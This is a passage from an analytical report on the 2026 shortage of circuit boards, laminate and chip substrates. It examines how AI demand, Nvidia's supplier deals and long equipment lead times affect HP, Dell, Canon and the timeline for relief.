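Unimicron will add its capacity at the Guangfu plant in Hsinchu. Wang describes Nvidia's money for Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron as prepayments. 杨 uses that word only for Ibiden, and gives a rough amount for that payment but none for the other two. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) describes the Samsung deal as a joint investment in dedicated lines.

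Nvidia agreed to prepay $1.1 billion to a chip-testing company, and its packaging agreements with Amkor total nearly $3 billion. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of its supply chain.

The October deals with the three substrate makers set a shared target of 2.5 times current capacity within three years, or growth of about 36% a year. Wang applies the target to the suppliers' own capacity, while 杨 applies it only to the capacity available for Nvidia's products. 杨's version is more likely, since Nvidia has little reason to pay for substrates that go to Intel. If so, the target does not show how much supply will grow for other buyers.

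Most of this capacity comes from new or expanded lines, so it does not directly take substrates from other customers, although the new lines will need scarce T-glass. The exception is Samsung Electro-Mechanics' immediate supply to Nvidia, which leaves less for its other customers straight away unless the lines were idle. It is not public whether any of those customers were buying substrates for PC chips.

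### What is only reported

Other arrangements are less certain. Unimicron bought a plant in Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone in September 2026 for more than NT$10 billion (about $308 million), but Nvidia's reported "strong backing" for it is unconfirmed. The talks Wang describes between Nvidia and AT&S, Nan Ya PCB and Zhen Ding's subsidiary LIST are also unconfirmed. Wang named Kinsus along with these companies in late October, three weeks before Nvidia announced its agreement with Kinsus. That makes the other talks more believable, though any of them could still fail.

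On 30 November, Ibiden said it would build four more factory buildings in Gifu Prefecture, at a reported cost of about ¥2 trillion ($12.5 billion). *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ibiden's board has approved ¥171.5 billion as a first step, about 9% of the reported cost. Ibiden can still postpone decisions on the rest if AI orders weaken.

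Wang also reports that AMD has invested separately in substrates, packaging and testing, and that AMD's and Nvidia's deals let Taiwanese suppliers plan into 2029 and 2030. AMD also makes PC processors, so some of that capacity could eventually help PC makers. But Wang links the investments to demand for AI chips, and AMD would have the same reason as Intel to serve data centres first.

### What PC makers can offer

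Five years ago, PC makers were among the buyers whose demand made substrates scarce. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Fortune (2021) that demand for PCs, gaming cards and cloud services had turned substrates into a bottleneck. Suppliers expanded, and then substrate sales fell by more than a quarter in 2023. Suppliers that went through that slump are likely to want more than a PC maker's forecast before they add capacity.

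Volume is the main advantage PC makers still have in competing for boards. Even after a poor year, customers will buy roughly 255 million PCs in 2026, and a large laptop order can keep a production line running the same product for weeks. PC boards are also easier to make than AI boards, so factories scrap fewer of them. HP and Dell have bought from some of their suppliers for decades, directly or through contract manufacturers, and may be slow to return to a supplier that drops them for a better offer.

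Contract manufacturers may have more leverage over board makers than the PC brands do. Quanta and Wistron assemble both laptops and AI servers, so a board maker that refuses their laptop orders could risk losing more profitable server orders. This would work only if the same board maker supplies both and the manufacturer is willing to use its leverage for its low-margin laptop business.

PC orders could also help protect a supplier against a fall in AI spending. AI demand has helped raise memory prices, which is reducing PC sales. If AI spending fell, memory would probably get cheaper, and PC sales could recover as server orders disappeared. A cautious board maker might therefore keep some laptop customers even if it earned slightly less from them per press hour.

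PC margins are thin, and sales are shrinking. If PC sales fall by 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, as Intel expects, they will be about a fifth lower than in 2025. A supplier that kept reserving as many slots for PCs as it did in 2025 would then have about a fifth of them empty. PC makers can promise to pay for unused slots, but that shifts the risk of falling sales from the supplier to them.

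### Small motherboard and graphics card makers

HP and Dell are much better placed to get scarce boards and substrates than a company that sells only motherboards or graphics cards. A factory has to prepare drilling programs, tooling and electrical tests for every new design, and this costs about as much for 2,000 boards as for 200,000, so small orders bring in less profit. A small company also has less cash for prepayments, and its supplier loses little by failing to fill its orders.

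A small motherboard maker has some advantages in getting boards. A small order can fit into a gap between two large ones, as long as the factory has laminate. Ordinary desktop motherboards are also simpler than thin laptop boards, so more factories can make them. A motherboard maker may therefore be able to change supplier while a laptop maker is still waiting for the one factory that has already approved its design.

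Orders for graphics card boards are harder to place because the boards have more layers and carry faster memory signals. Card makers also depend on Nvidia or AMD for the main chip, and they cannot finish a card without the chip, its memory and the board. These are reasons to expect small companies to do worse on average, but there is little public data on how much supply they have lost.

### Canon's medical business

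The shortage also affects companies outside the PC industry. Canon could not get enough boards, even though it makes CT and MRI scanners, which sell for far more than laptops.

Canon expects to lose ¥90 billion in medical sales in 2026, only part of it because of the board shortage. According to 日本時事新聞's *キヤノン1〜9月期、純利益12％増の2464億円 医療機器の部材不足で通期予想下げ* (2026) (roughly, "Canon's nine-month profit rises 12%, but parts shortages in medical equipment lower its forecast"), Canon had already expected to lose about ¥45 billion because of a troubled change of production system and a fire at a supplier. It planned to return to normal production in September, but from August boards and the electronic components mounted on them became hard to buy, which Canon blames on AI demand. The additional ¥45 billion is therefore the better estimate of the board shortage's effect, though it also includes losses from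 the shortage of those components.

Canon's explanation is more credible because the company had already admitted the problems with its own system. It now expects normal production no earlier than the second quarter of 2027. The medical division's forecast operating profit for 2026 has fallen from ¥22.8 billion to ¥3.6 billion. Meanwhile, Canon is looking for alternative boards, rearranging delivery dates and lending equipment to hospitals.

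Canon estimates that lower medical sales will reduce its operating profit by about ¥30 billion. In theory, it could have paid almost that much extra for the missing parts and still lost less money, so it probably didn't just refuse to pay a little more. A scanner maker buys small numbers of many different boards, and changing one may mean testing the equipment again, so it can't easily buy whatever is available. Offering more money would also help little if no approved supplier has the material or a free production slot.

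### Should some customers go first?

The Global Electronics Association wants governments to use priority allocation, so that suppliers fill orders for defence, aerospace, medical equipment and critical infrastructure first. It argues that hyperscalers are reserving the available supply and making customers in these sectors wait behind them, Evertiq reports.

The effect on PC makers would depend on which customers gave up capacity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a factory makes 100 boards a day, with 50 for AI customers under contract, 7 for priority customers and 43 for everyone else, including PC makers. If the priority customers need 10 and the AI contracts stay in place, the other customers get 40, a loss of 7%. If the AI customers share the cut proportionally, the other customers lose only about 3%. PC makers would therefore have reason to oppose a rule that exempted existing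 contracts.

The best argument for priority is that a missing board can do harm far out of proportion to its price. A hospital waiting for a scanner cannot outbid Nvidia for a production slot, and the supplier does not suffer the consequences of the delay. Defence and medical customers also tend to use approved designs for many years, so they find it harder to switch to another board. If their orders are as small as in the example, giving them priority would take little supply from other customers.

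Giving critical infrastructure priority would not increase the supply of boards, and the category is broad. The US government's list of critical sectors includes information technology and communications, so a hyperscaler could argue that its data centres qualify. PC makers could then end up behind both hospitals and AI companies. Customers may also be less willing to prepay for a new factory if a government can give their production slots to someone else, which would make expansion harder to finance.

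Most of the factories are in Asia, where American or European priority rules would not apply. The US government can tell an American board maker which orders to fill first, but even that company may have to wait for Asian glass cloth or laminate. Such rules would therefore probably affect HP and Dell only slightly, unless China, Taiwan or Japan adopted similar ones.

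## What the shortage means for HP's and Dell's 2027 plans

A new laptop usually takes 12 to 18 months from first plan to launch, so HP and Dell had designed many of their 2027 models before Nikkei's article appeared. They can still change how many they build, depending on the parts they can get.

### The calendar of one laptop

The dates below are for an invented laptop that goes into production on 17 May 2027. Real schedules vary by a few months.

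| When | What the PC maker decides or does |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Chooses the processor, screen, thickness and target price |
| Summer 2026 | Draws the main board's wiring and fixes its layer count and laminate |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | Builds prototypes, tests them and corrects faults |
| Before production | Orders boards in volume |
| 17 May 2027 | Starts production |
| June 2027 | Launches the laptop |

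With the old six-week lead time, the PC maker could order its boards on 5 April, after the tests. In November, the Global Electronics Association reported lead times of 16 to 20 weeks, which means the PC maker has to order between 28 December and 25 January. If the lead time is six months, it has to order on 16 November, when the first prototypes may only just be working.

Ordering boards early is risky because tests often lead to small wiring changes. If an engineer finds a fault in February, the boards already in production may have to be scrapped. But if the PC maker waits for the tests before ordering, it will probably launch late.

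On this schedule, the wiring for an early-summer laptop had already been designed when Nikkei published its report. Designers could still adapt a model for late 2027, but only if they knew which laminate would be available a year later.

### Why a new laminate means new tests

A fast signal needs a wire with a steady impedance, which is the ratio of the signal's voltage to its current. Where the impedance changes, part of the signal bounces back. For a wire on the surface of a board, engineers often use this approximation:

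$$Z \approx \frac{87}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + 1.41}} \ln\left(\frac{5.98\,h}{0.8\,w + t}\right)$$

Here *Z* is the impedance in ohms, *ε* describes how the insulation responds to an electric field (about 4.2 for FR-4), *h* is the thickness of the insulation under the wire, and *w* and *t* are the wire's width and thickness. A wire 0.15 millimetres wide and 0.035 millimetres thick, on 0.1 millimetres of FR-4, has an impedance of about 50 ohms.

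If the board maker runs out of that prepreg and offers one that is 0.08 millimetres thick after pressing, the impedance falls to about 41 ohms. That is a drop of 17%, and designers typically allow 10% either way. To get back to 50 ohms, the designer has to narrow the wire to about 0.11 millimetres and do the same for the other fast wires on that layer. Changing the resin has less effect, since lowering *ε* from 4.2 to 3.9 raises the impedance by only 3%.

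A substitute laminate with the same thickness may need only new tests, while one with a different glass cloth may need a new layout. Besides signals, the tests cover how flat the board stays during soldering and how long the solder joints last, because laminates expand by different amounts. The PC maker may also have to measure the laptop's radio emissions again and check that the safety certification covers the new material.

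Changing the board factory raises similar problems even if the laminate stays the same, because each factory etches, presses and plates slightly differently. The new factory has to make samples, and the PC maker cuts some of them open to inspect the plated holes and repeatedly heats and cools others. For an ordinary laptop board, this normally takes weeks or months, which is long enough to miss a launch but much less than the years that a new substrate supplier can need.

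### How a cheap part stops an expensive product

A PC maker can build only as many PCs as its scarcest part allows:

$$\text{PCs built} = \min_i \left(\frac{\text{supply of part } i}{\text{quantity of part } i \text{ per PC}}\right)$$

A PC maker with boards for 90 PCs, memory for 95 and processors for 100 can build 90. Five more boards would raise that to 95, at which point memory becomes the limit. To reach 100, the company needs ten more boards in total and memory for five more PCs. If customers want only 85 PCs, none of these purchases helps.

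The formula also gives the maximum value of an extra board. If each additional laptop earns $100 after the cost of all its parts, the PC maker could pay up to $100 above the normal price for each of the first five extra boards without losing money. A sixth would be worth nothing until more memory arrives.

Boards are harder to share between laptop models than memory chips, which can often go into more than one model. Suppose a company has 50 customers for model A and 50 for model B, with 60 boards for A and 30 for B. It can sell only 80 laptops from its 90 boards, because the ten spare model A boards do not fit model B.

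### What a doubled board price adds

HP's chief financial officer, Karen Parkhill, told analysts on 24 November that memory and storage rose from 15–18% of the company's PC materials cost at the start of its 2026 financial year to close to 40% by the final quarter. *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates* (Alspach, 2026) gives no such share for circuit boards, so their cost in this example is an assumption.

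A laptop that HP sells for $1,000 might contain $800 of materials, with $320 going to memory and storage and $480 to everything else. A year earlier, memory and storage made up about 16.5% of the cost of materials. If the other parts cost the same then, the materials cost about $575 in total, including about $95 for memory and storage. Memory and storage have therefore added about $225 to the cost of the laptop.

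If the bare main board costs $15 and the smaller boards cost $10 together, doubling those prices would add $25, or about 3% of the materials cost. If the boards cost $40 in total, doubling their price would add 5%. Nikkei's Taiwanese source described a twelvefold rise in laminate prices. If laminate and prepreg originally made up a quarter of the $25, even that rise would add only about $69, less than a third of the increase from memory and storage.

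But $25 is a lot compared with HP's profit. The operating margin of its PC division fell to 3.0% in the quarter to October, from 5.8% a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026). That margin is $30 on a $1,000 laptop, and HP would keep $5 of it if it absorbed the whole increase. If it raised the price by 2.5% and sold just as many laptops, its profit in dollars would stay the same.

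### A market that is already shrinking

The market research firm IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, down 20.1% from a year earlier. HP's shipments fell by 30.9% and Dell's by 25%. A board shortage is unlikely to explain why both did worse than the market, because as large customers they should be better placed than most to get boards.

IDC attributes part of the market's fall to distributors reducing their stocks. Shipments measure what PC makers send out, so they can fall even if customers are still buying PCs that distributors already had. If a distributor sells 100 PCs but wants ten fewer in stock, it orders only 90. Once its stock is low enough, its orders can recover without any change in sales. HP's difficulty in finding boards is not what reduces these distributors' orders.

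HP's own results also show a fall in volume. PC units fell 29% in the three months to October, while PC revenue rose 14% (TechPowerUp, *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*). Revenue per PC rose by about 61% overall, 71% for business PCs and 35% for consumer PCs. These figures are not exact prices because the division also sells accessories. Price increases and a shift to more expensive models both contributed to the rise, but the figures do not separate their effects.

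Units fell more steeply than in the previous quarter, when they fell 16%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP Inc. Q3 2026* (2026). If the worldwide market falls another 10%, as Intel forecasts, it will be roughly 230 million PCs in 2027.

A PC maker can run short of boards even as its sales fall, if supply falls faster. If it bought 100 boards in 2025 and needs 80 in 2027, but its suppliers offer only 70, it is ten short. That would fit what the unnamed PC executive told Nikkei.

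High memory prices may be hiding a board shortage by reducing PC sales. If memory became cheaper and sales recovered, the same supply of boards could limit PC production.

### What HP said in November

HP's executives blamed memory and storage. In the results announcement, the interim chief executive, Bruce Broussard, mentioned "memory and storage cost pressures", and Parkhill called the 2027 forecast a prudent view of continued pressure on costs and demand. According to Alspach, Parkhill predicted on the call that memory and storage costs would keep rising, though more slowly than in the past year, and that processor costs would rise by less. Circuit boards do not appear in these comments or in Alspach's account of the call.

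That is fairly good evidence that boards were not HP's largest cost problem. It is weaker evidence about supply, since a company can have trouble getting a part that hardly affects its average costs. HP also has little to gain from publicly telling its board suppliers how badly it needs them.

HP's inventory grew by 11 days in one quarter, to 84 days, or $12.3 billion. A board shortage could cause this, because memory and processors pile up when there are no boards to put them on. Unsold PCs could also cause it, as could buying memory before it got more expensive. The total, which also includes printers, does not show which explanation is right.

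HP expects adjusted earnings of $3.15 to $3.45 a share in the financial year to October 2027, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026). That range is not directly comparable with the $3.33 it reported for 2026, though the two look about level. The 2026 figure includes $0.26 from tariff refunds, and from 2027 HP will leave out the cost of paying employees in shares, which makes adjusted earnings look higher than they would under the old method.

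HP's next chief executive, Emma Walmsley, starts on 4 January. By then the company will either have ordered boards for many of its spring models or be late in ordering them.

### Dell sells the servers too

AI demand contributes to the shortages Dell faces, but it is also the company's main source of growth. For the quarter to 30 October, Dell Technologies (2026) reported PC revenue of $12.9 billion, up 3%, and PC operating profit of $704 million, down 6%. Revenue from servers, storage and networking was $42.0 billion, and operating profit from them quadrupled to $7.1 billion. That division earned 91% of the two divisions' combined operating profit, up from 70% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网科技's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026) (roughly, "Dell's third-quarter revenue doubles to $54.9 billion, with $22 billion from AI servers").

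Dell earned about 17 cents per dollar of sales in its server and storage division and 5.5 cents in PCs. This gives it a strong reason to put a scarce part in a server when both divisions can use it.

Dell has already started moving inputs from PC manufacturing to AI systems, Supply Chain Dive reports. On the company's call of 1 September, chief operating officer Jeff Clarke said the shift began earlier in the year, after Dell saw signs that the PC market would soften. A bare laptop board can't be used in a server, so these inputs were presumably memory, storage and other parts that both products use. In the example with boards for 90 PCs and memory for 95, if Dell moved memory for ten PCs to AI systems, it could build only 85 PCs and would have five boards left over.

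Dell's PC revenue grew by 20% in the three months to July, but by only 3% in the three months to October. Over the same periods, consumer sales went from growing by 7% to shrinking by 15%. The slowdown Clarke had expected and the loss of parts to servers could both have contributed.

On the same September call, Clarke came closer to discussing the board shortage than anyone at HP did in November. 鲍 reports in *戴尔电话会：“缺的就是DRAM、DRAM、DRAM！”* ("Dell's call: what's missing is DRAM, DRAM, DRAM!") that Clarke named working memory first and flash storage second, followed by occasional shortages of processors and disk drives. He listed ABF substrates and T-glass further down, along with power chips and optical parts. He was describing supply across the company and did not say whether PCs or servers were short of substrates, nor did he mention ordinary circuit boards.

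In November, the executives' comments in Dell's announcement were about AI orders, profits and payments to shareholders. They did not mention boards either.

Dell's AI backlog (orders accepted but not yet delivered) grew from $95 billion at the end of July to $132.3 billion at the end of October. At the latest quarter's rate of $22.0 billion, the backlog would take six quarters to deliver. According to *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026), Clarke told analysts that Dell checks every order to see whether the customer has access to money, land and power. These checks make cancellations less likely, but Dell can't tell from them whether a customer's AI business will still need the servers in 2028.

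Clarke also expects supply to fall further behind demand in 2027 than in 2026, according to 杨's (2026) report on the November call, *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* ("Dell's AI server backlog passes $132 billion"). In September, Michael Dell, the chief executive, told investors that the shortage was "probably worse in 2027 than in 2026". Burke (2026), in *Dell CEO Michael Dell*, makes clear that he was talking about semiconductors, so this is not a forecast for circuit boards. The company benefits when customers worry about supply, because they order earlier and complain less about the price.

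Dell's method of buying memory would not work well for boards. Dell signs long-term supply agreements but buys the memory only shortly before assembly, according to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026) ("Michael Dell says the memory shortage is far from over, holding back about $95 billion of AI server orders"). Unlike memory, which is a standard part that many products can use, a main board fits one design, and the factory starts making it only after Dell orders it.

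### HP's reported move to China

HP has reportedly moved some PC production to China. The board shortage would be a plausible reason, though moving assembly would shorten the 16-to-20-week wait only slightly and would not increase the supply of laminate. More than half of the world's boards come from Chinese factories, so a nearby PC assembler could receive them sooner and settle problems faster. But boards are small and light, and PC makers can fly them to Thailand or Vietnam in days.

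The move would also conflict with HP's earlier wish for suppliers outside China. Lower tariffs might be a simpler explanation for it. HP's tariff refunds show that its tariff costs had changed, but they don't show which countries the change applied to. Alspach's account of the November call does not mention the move, so any connection with circuit boards is a guess.

### What they can do about it

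HP and Dell can commit to boards earlier and order more than they expect to need. This makes more sense for a cheap part than for an expensive one. If a missing board costs the company $100 in lost profit and an unused one costs it $25, the sensible order is large enough to cover demand in 80% of cases:

$$\frac{100}{100 + 25} = 0.8$$

That is more than the average forecast. Suppose the board price doubles and the PC maker absorbs the increase. The profit falls to $75 and an unused board costs $50, so the figure drops to 60%. Higher prices therefore reduce over-ordering but do not eliminate it at these numbers. The calculation also assumes the other parts will arrive.

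Orders like these also make the shortage look worse than it is. Michael Dell said in September that the company watches for double ordering and does not see it, but he was referring to orders from Dell's customers, not Dell's own orders for parts.

Money should not be the main obstacle to early commitments. If HP sold 40 million PCs in a year, with $25 of boards in each, it would spend $1 billion on boards. Paying for a quarter of them in advance would take $250 million, compared with free cash flow of $3.3 billion in its 2026 financial year. Paying in advance would be a change for HP, though. Its unpaid bills to suppliers equaled 155 days of costs at the end of October, so it normally pays about five months after receiving the goods. Even paying board makers sooner after delivery might win it some goodwill.

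HP and Dell could also improve their position by giving board makers better forecasts. Supply Chain Dive reports that Dell's own large customers move up the queue by sharing their expected demand. EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026) describes delays of 60 to 120 days for AI projects when customers involve Dell late. But a laptop forecast is less useful to board makers when the market has just shrunk by a fifth.

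A second board supplier helps when one factory is full, but it helps less when laminate is short, because both factories may buy from the same producer. HP or its contract manufacturer could instead agree on a volume of laminate directly with the producer and have it delivered to whichever board maker has spare capacity. HP would then have to approve that laminate at both factories before it needs them, which takes engineers away from new models.

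Redesigning a circuit board to use less material takes longer, and it is too late to do this for the first half of 2027. Reducing a board from ten copper layers to eight cuts the number of insulating gaps from nine to seven, which saves about 22% of the insulation. A slightly thicker laptop could also use a wider range of glass cloth. But the designer has to fit the same wiring into fewer layers, which may require a larger board and cancel part of the saving. It is quicker to keep the 2026 board and change the screen, case or software around it, as long as the new processor fits the same contacts.

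HP and Dell could make better use of the boards they receive by selling fewer models. If HP sold one laptop instead of models A and B in the earlier example, all 90 boards would fit it, and HP could sell 90 laptops instead of 80, provided customers accepted the remaining model. Both companies could also reserve boards for the laptops that earn them the most. Their sales are already moving that way, since both did better with businesses than with consumers, but expensive memory would push them that way even without a board shortage.

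Raising prices is the easiest response, and both companies were already doing it. "We're repricing, it feels like, every day," Clarke said in May, according to Supply Chain Dive. Higher prices normally reduce a PC maker's sales, but not when a shortage of boards already limits them. If customers want 80 laptops and HP has boards for only 76, it can raise the price until demand falls to 76 without losing any sales. Any further increase would leave it with unused boards.

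## How long the shortage could last

The shortage will end when suppliers catch up with orders or when customers cut them. Most forecasts have supply catching up in 2028 at the earliest. Orders could fall much sooner, because some may be for boards that nobody needs.

### New factories and their start dates

Several companies are expanding production of boards, laminate and copper foil. The dates below come from Evertiq, except Victory Giant's, which comes from the 2025 Nikkei Asia article on KrASIA.

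| Company and place | Product | Start date or latest news |
|---|---|---|
| Victory Giant, Thailand | Boards, mainly for AI | Installing equipment in its second Thai plant in 2025 |
| Ventec, Thailand | Laminate | Opened in October 2026 |
| Doosan, Thailand | Laminate | Announced in May 2026 |
| Panasonic Industry | AI-related capacity | ¥92 billion investment, announced in November 2026 |
| Mitsui Kinzoku, Malaysia | Copper foil | Production starts in April 2031 |

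Evertiq gives no production start dates for the Doosan or Panasonic projects. Tstronic estimates that new furnaces and production lines take 18 to 30 months. Doosan would then start between late 2027 and late 2028, and Panasonic between spring 2028 and spring 2029. By the same estimate, any new supply in 2027 has to come from projects that were under way by mid-2026, such as Nittobo's new glass plant, which is due to ship its first cloth in July 2027.

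Mitsui Kinzoku's plant will open too late to help with this shortage. According to Tstronic, Goldman Sachs projects that supply of very smooth copper foil will be 38% short in 2028, almost the same as in 2027.

In Thailand, the companies with AI orders have expanded fastest. Victory Giant was fitting out its second factory less than a year after buying its first, and an equipment supplier expected it to order about 100 more machines for Thailand and Vietnam in 2026. Unimicron had land for up to five plants, but planned to start with boards for satellites and games consoles. KCE, the largest Thai board maker, also had land but had not decided when to expand on a large scale. Many of the newcomers had only one or two production lines.

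A Taiwanese research centre quoted in the same article forecast that Thai board output would grow from $3.5 billion in 2024 to $5.62 billion in 2030. That increase equals about 2.5% of world board sales in 2025. The forecast predates the 2026 boom and is probably too low, but even twice that growth would be small compared with the world market.

### Why more board factories do not mean more boards

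A new board factory cannot increase total output if existing factories already use all the available laminate, and it can reduce output if its yield is lower than theirs. Suppose there is enough laminate to start 1,000 AI boards, and established factories have a yield of 65%, so they make 650 good boards. If a new factory with a yield of 50% outbids them for a fifth of the laminate, it makes 100 good boards and they make 520, which reduces the total to 620.

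New laminate plants have the same problem with their own materials, glass cloth and copper foil. Ventec's Thai plant could shorten delivery times to nearby board makers, but it will add to the world's supply of laminate only if it gets cloth that other laminate makers would not have used.

New board factories could still help PC makers later. If AI customers move their orders to the new plants, older factories that make boards for both AI customers and laptops could make more laptop boards, provided they get enough FR-4.

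### Machines and materials in 2027

Unimicron's chairman, S.C. Chien, described the equipment delays in a keynote at the TPCA Show, a circuit board trade fair in Taipei, in October 2026. According to TechRadar, he said that waits had grown for more than 80% of production equipment and had more than doubled for over a fifth of it. The wait for some key machines was 30 months. An unnamed board maker gave Nikkei the same figure for some of its orders.

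A factory can't run until it has all its machines, so the slowest delivery matters more than the average. If a production line needs ten kinds of machine and each has a one-in-five chance of a doubled wait, the chance of avoiding any doubled waits is about 11%. The delays are probably related, which would make the real chance somewhat higher. A board maker that ordered a machine with a 30-month wait at the time of the keynote will receive it in April 2029.

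Chien also warned that low-expansion glass cloth, copper-clad laminate and ABF could fall about 20% short of demand in 2027. Supply would have to grow by 25% to close that gap, or by more if demand kept rising. TechRadar's summary does not separate FR-4 from low-loss laminate, so the shortfall for ordinary PC boards could be smaller or larger.

The shortage would hit customers without guaranteed supply hardest. For example, suppliers might have 80 units of material to fill orders for 100. If contracts guarantee half of those orders in full, the other customers would get 30 units instead of 50, a shortfall of 40%.

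Unimicron buys these materials, so it has no interest in driving up their price. But a shortage of them gives it a reason to charge more for boards and substrates, and Chien's forecast would help justify the higher prices.

### Could Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

China already makes more than half of the world's boards, and some of the longest waits are at Chinese factories. The Chinese AI board maker that Evertiq reported on in July was sold out until 2028.

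Chinese suppliers have a better chance of easing the shortage of ordinary boards. They know how to make FR-4, customers have already approved it, and many Chinese factories that make two- to four-layer boards were partly idle in June. Those factories need laminate. Kingboard and its competitors could make more if they had enough ordinary glass cloth and stopped moving capacity to low-loss grades. They have little reason to stop while AI customers pay more, and a new glass furnace would probably not be ready before 2028.

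Chinese companies' yields for the best low-expansion glass are still too low. A company that raised its yields enough in early 2027 would still have to get its cloth approved. If approval took 12 to 18 months, as it does for a new laminate, the company could not sell much of the cloth before 2028.

Building in Thailand helps Chinese board makers keep American PC brands that want suppliers outside China, but those plants still depend on imported materials.

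Ordinary boards could therefore become easier to get before AI boards do, though probably not in the first half of 2027. The first sign would be falling FR-4 prices in China, but they were still rising in November.

### What the order figures cover

The main evidence that demand is running far ahead of supply comes from the Global Electronics Association's November alert. In the year to September, board orders rose by 56.1%, while shipments rose by 13.3%.

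The alert's figures almost certainly come from the association's monthly survey of North America, though Evertiq's report on the alert does not name a region. Evertiq's *North American PCB shipments up 23.5% in August as orders pull back* (2026) shows shipments in that survey up 15.5% for January to August. The Global Electronics Association's *North American PCB Orders Surge as September Shipments Fall 6.4%* (2026) shows them down 6.4% in September. If each month is weighted equally, shipments were up about 13% for the nine months, which matches the alert.

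The order figures are also consistent. Year-to-date orders were up 38.7% through August and 56.1% through September, so September's orders had to be nearly three times those of a year earlier. Evertiq's *North American PCB shipments up 40% in October* (2026) reports that October's orders were 79.2% higher than in October 2025 even after falling 36.6% from September, which puts September's orders at about 2.8 times those of October 2025.

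The Global Electronics Association's *North American PCB Demand Strengthens as July Bookings Surge 62%* (2026) is based on a survey of a sample of manufacturers that sell in the United States and Canada. HP, Dell and their contract manufacturers buy most of their laptop boards in Asia, so the survey probably misses nearly all of those boards. The association's chief economist, Shawn DuBravac, attributes the growth to data centres, fast networks, aerospace and defence. Any backlog estimate calculated from these figures, including the one of about three months' production, is therefore a poor guide to the backlog at a laptop-board factory in China.

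The size of the gap is also uncertain. Evertiq reports that orders rose 70.8% and shipments 23.3% from January to October, but October alone could have raised the nine-month increases only to about 58% and 16%. The association may have revised its figures for earlier months or changed its sample. Something similar happened in August, when orders were 35% lower than a year earlier but the year-to-date increase still went up.

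Shipments have also grown from a low base. They fell 24.1% in September 2024 and rose 32% a year later, according to two reports by the trade magazine Circuits Assembly. After the 6.4% fall in September 2026, they were about 6% below their September 2023 level, assuming the samples are comparable. The survey measures shipments in dollars, and prices have risen since 2023, so the number of boards may have fallen further.

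### How much of the demand is real?

A factory running at full capacity ships the same number of boards whether its customers need everything they ordered or only part of it. The two hypothetical cases below produce the same figures as the alert, rounded to whole numbers.

| | True shortage | Double ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Boards customers need | 156 | 120 |
| Extra boards ordered as a precaution | 0 | 36 |
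| Total orders | 156 | 156 |
| Boards shipped | 113 | 113 |
| Boards customers need but do not get | 43 | 7 |

Double ordering can start from a real but modest shortage. Suppose customers need 100 boards and factories can make 80. Each customer gets 80% of its order, so next time customers order 125, hoping to receive 100. The factories still make only 80, which is now 64% of the orders, and customers respond by ordering 156. Orders have risen by 56% in two rounds, although customers need no more boards than before. The match with the association's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that a 20% shortfall can produce an increase that large.

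The dollar value of orders can also rise without a larger shortage or duplicate orders. If prices on new orders are 20% higher than a year ago, a 56% increase in dollars means only about 30% more boards. A customer that used to order six months' supply and now orders two years' supply also adds the whole amount to the total at once. The customer may need every board, but after this forward buying it will order less later.

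In the first three months of 2026, North American circuit board orders were 3.1% lower than a year earlier, according to the Global Electronics Association's *North American PCB Market Shows Mixed Signals* (2026). In May they were 102.8% higher than a year earlier, according to the association's *North American PCB Market Gains Momentum* (2026). The need for boards seldom doubles that quickly across a whole market. A few very large AI orders could have caused the jump, and so could customers reacting to that spring's longer lead times and material shortages.

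Orders to the companies that assemble finished electronics are slightly better evidence of real demand than board orders. In North America they more than doubled in October, while shipments lagged, according to Evertiq's *North American EMS orders more than double in October* (2026). If assemblers were only hoarding boards, board orders would have risen without a similar rise in orders for finished products. But the assemblers' customers could also be ordering too much.

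Suppliers can discourage duplicate orders. In a December 2021 interview published by I-Connect007, during the previous shortage, an industry source said suppliers were limiting customers to perhaps 10 or 20% more than their past orders and making orders harder to cancel. Some board suppliers now ask for payment in advance, which should have a similar effect. However, a customer that has paid for boards it does not need will still take delivery, then stop ordering until it has used them up.

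### Who expects what

Board suppliers mostly expect the shortage to last. In a May outlook, NCAB Group called the shortage a structural reset rather than a temporary disruption, according to Evertiq's *NCAB warns PCB supply chain is facing a structural reset* (2026). The laminate supplier with orders through 2030 is the most extreme case. These companies see orders first, but they also benefit when customers believe they must order now.

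Michael Dell was talking about server customers when he said the company sees no double ordering. Dell can check whether a customer has the money and electricity for the servers it orders, but it cannot see whether the same customer has placed a similar order with a competitor. Dell also has reason to reassure investors that its $132.3 billion backlog is sound.

Acer's Jason Chen, who accused memory makers (not board makers) of talking up scarcity, has the opposite interest, because Acer buys memory.

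Evertiq reports that the Global Electronics Association warns of a long shortage but also advises manufacturers to avoid double-booking, and wants governments to design support for new factories so that the factories can survive if forward buying unwinds and demand falls in 2027. The association's members make boards and would receive some of that support, so they gain little from warning that demand could fall, which makes the warning more believable.

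The one early sign of weaker AI demand so far came in late November, when TrendForce reported on I-Connect007 that Chinese cloud companies had reduced their memory orders for 2027. These cuts were to memory rather than circuit boards, and the companies may have had reasons that do not apply to American hyperscalers. But the cuts show that large AI customers can change their orders for 2027.

### When relief could come

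According to Evertiq, the association said in its alert that boards would stay scarce until at least mid-2027 and that it saw no meaningful relief before mid-2028. The earlier date is a minimum, and the association does not predict that supply will improve then. A PC maker that relies on the alert should plan for the shortage to last until mid-2028 or later, unless demand falls first.

Other forecasts also give the earliest date at which supply might improve:

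| Forecast by | Product | No easing before |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, cited by Tstronic | Specialty glass cloth | Second half of 2027 |
| Didrik Bech of Confidee | Glass cloth | Late 2027 |
| Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik | Glass cloth | 2028 |
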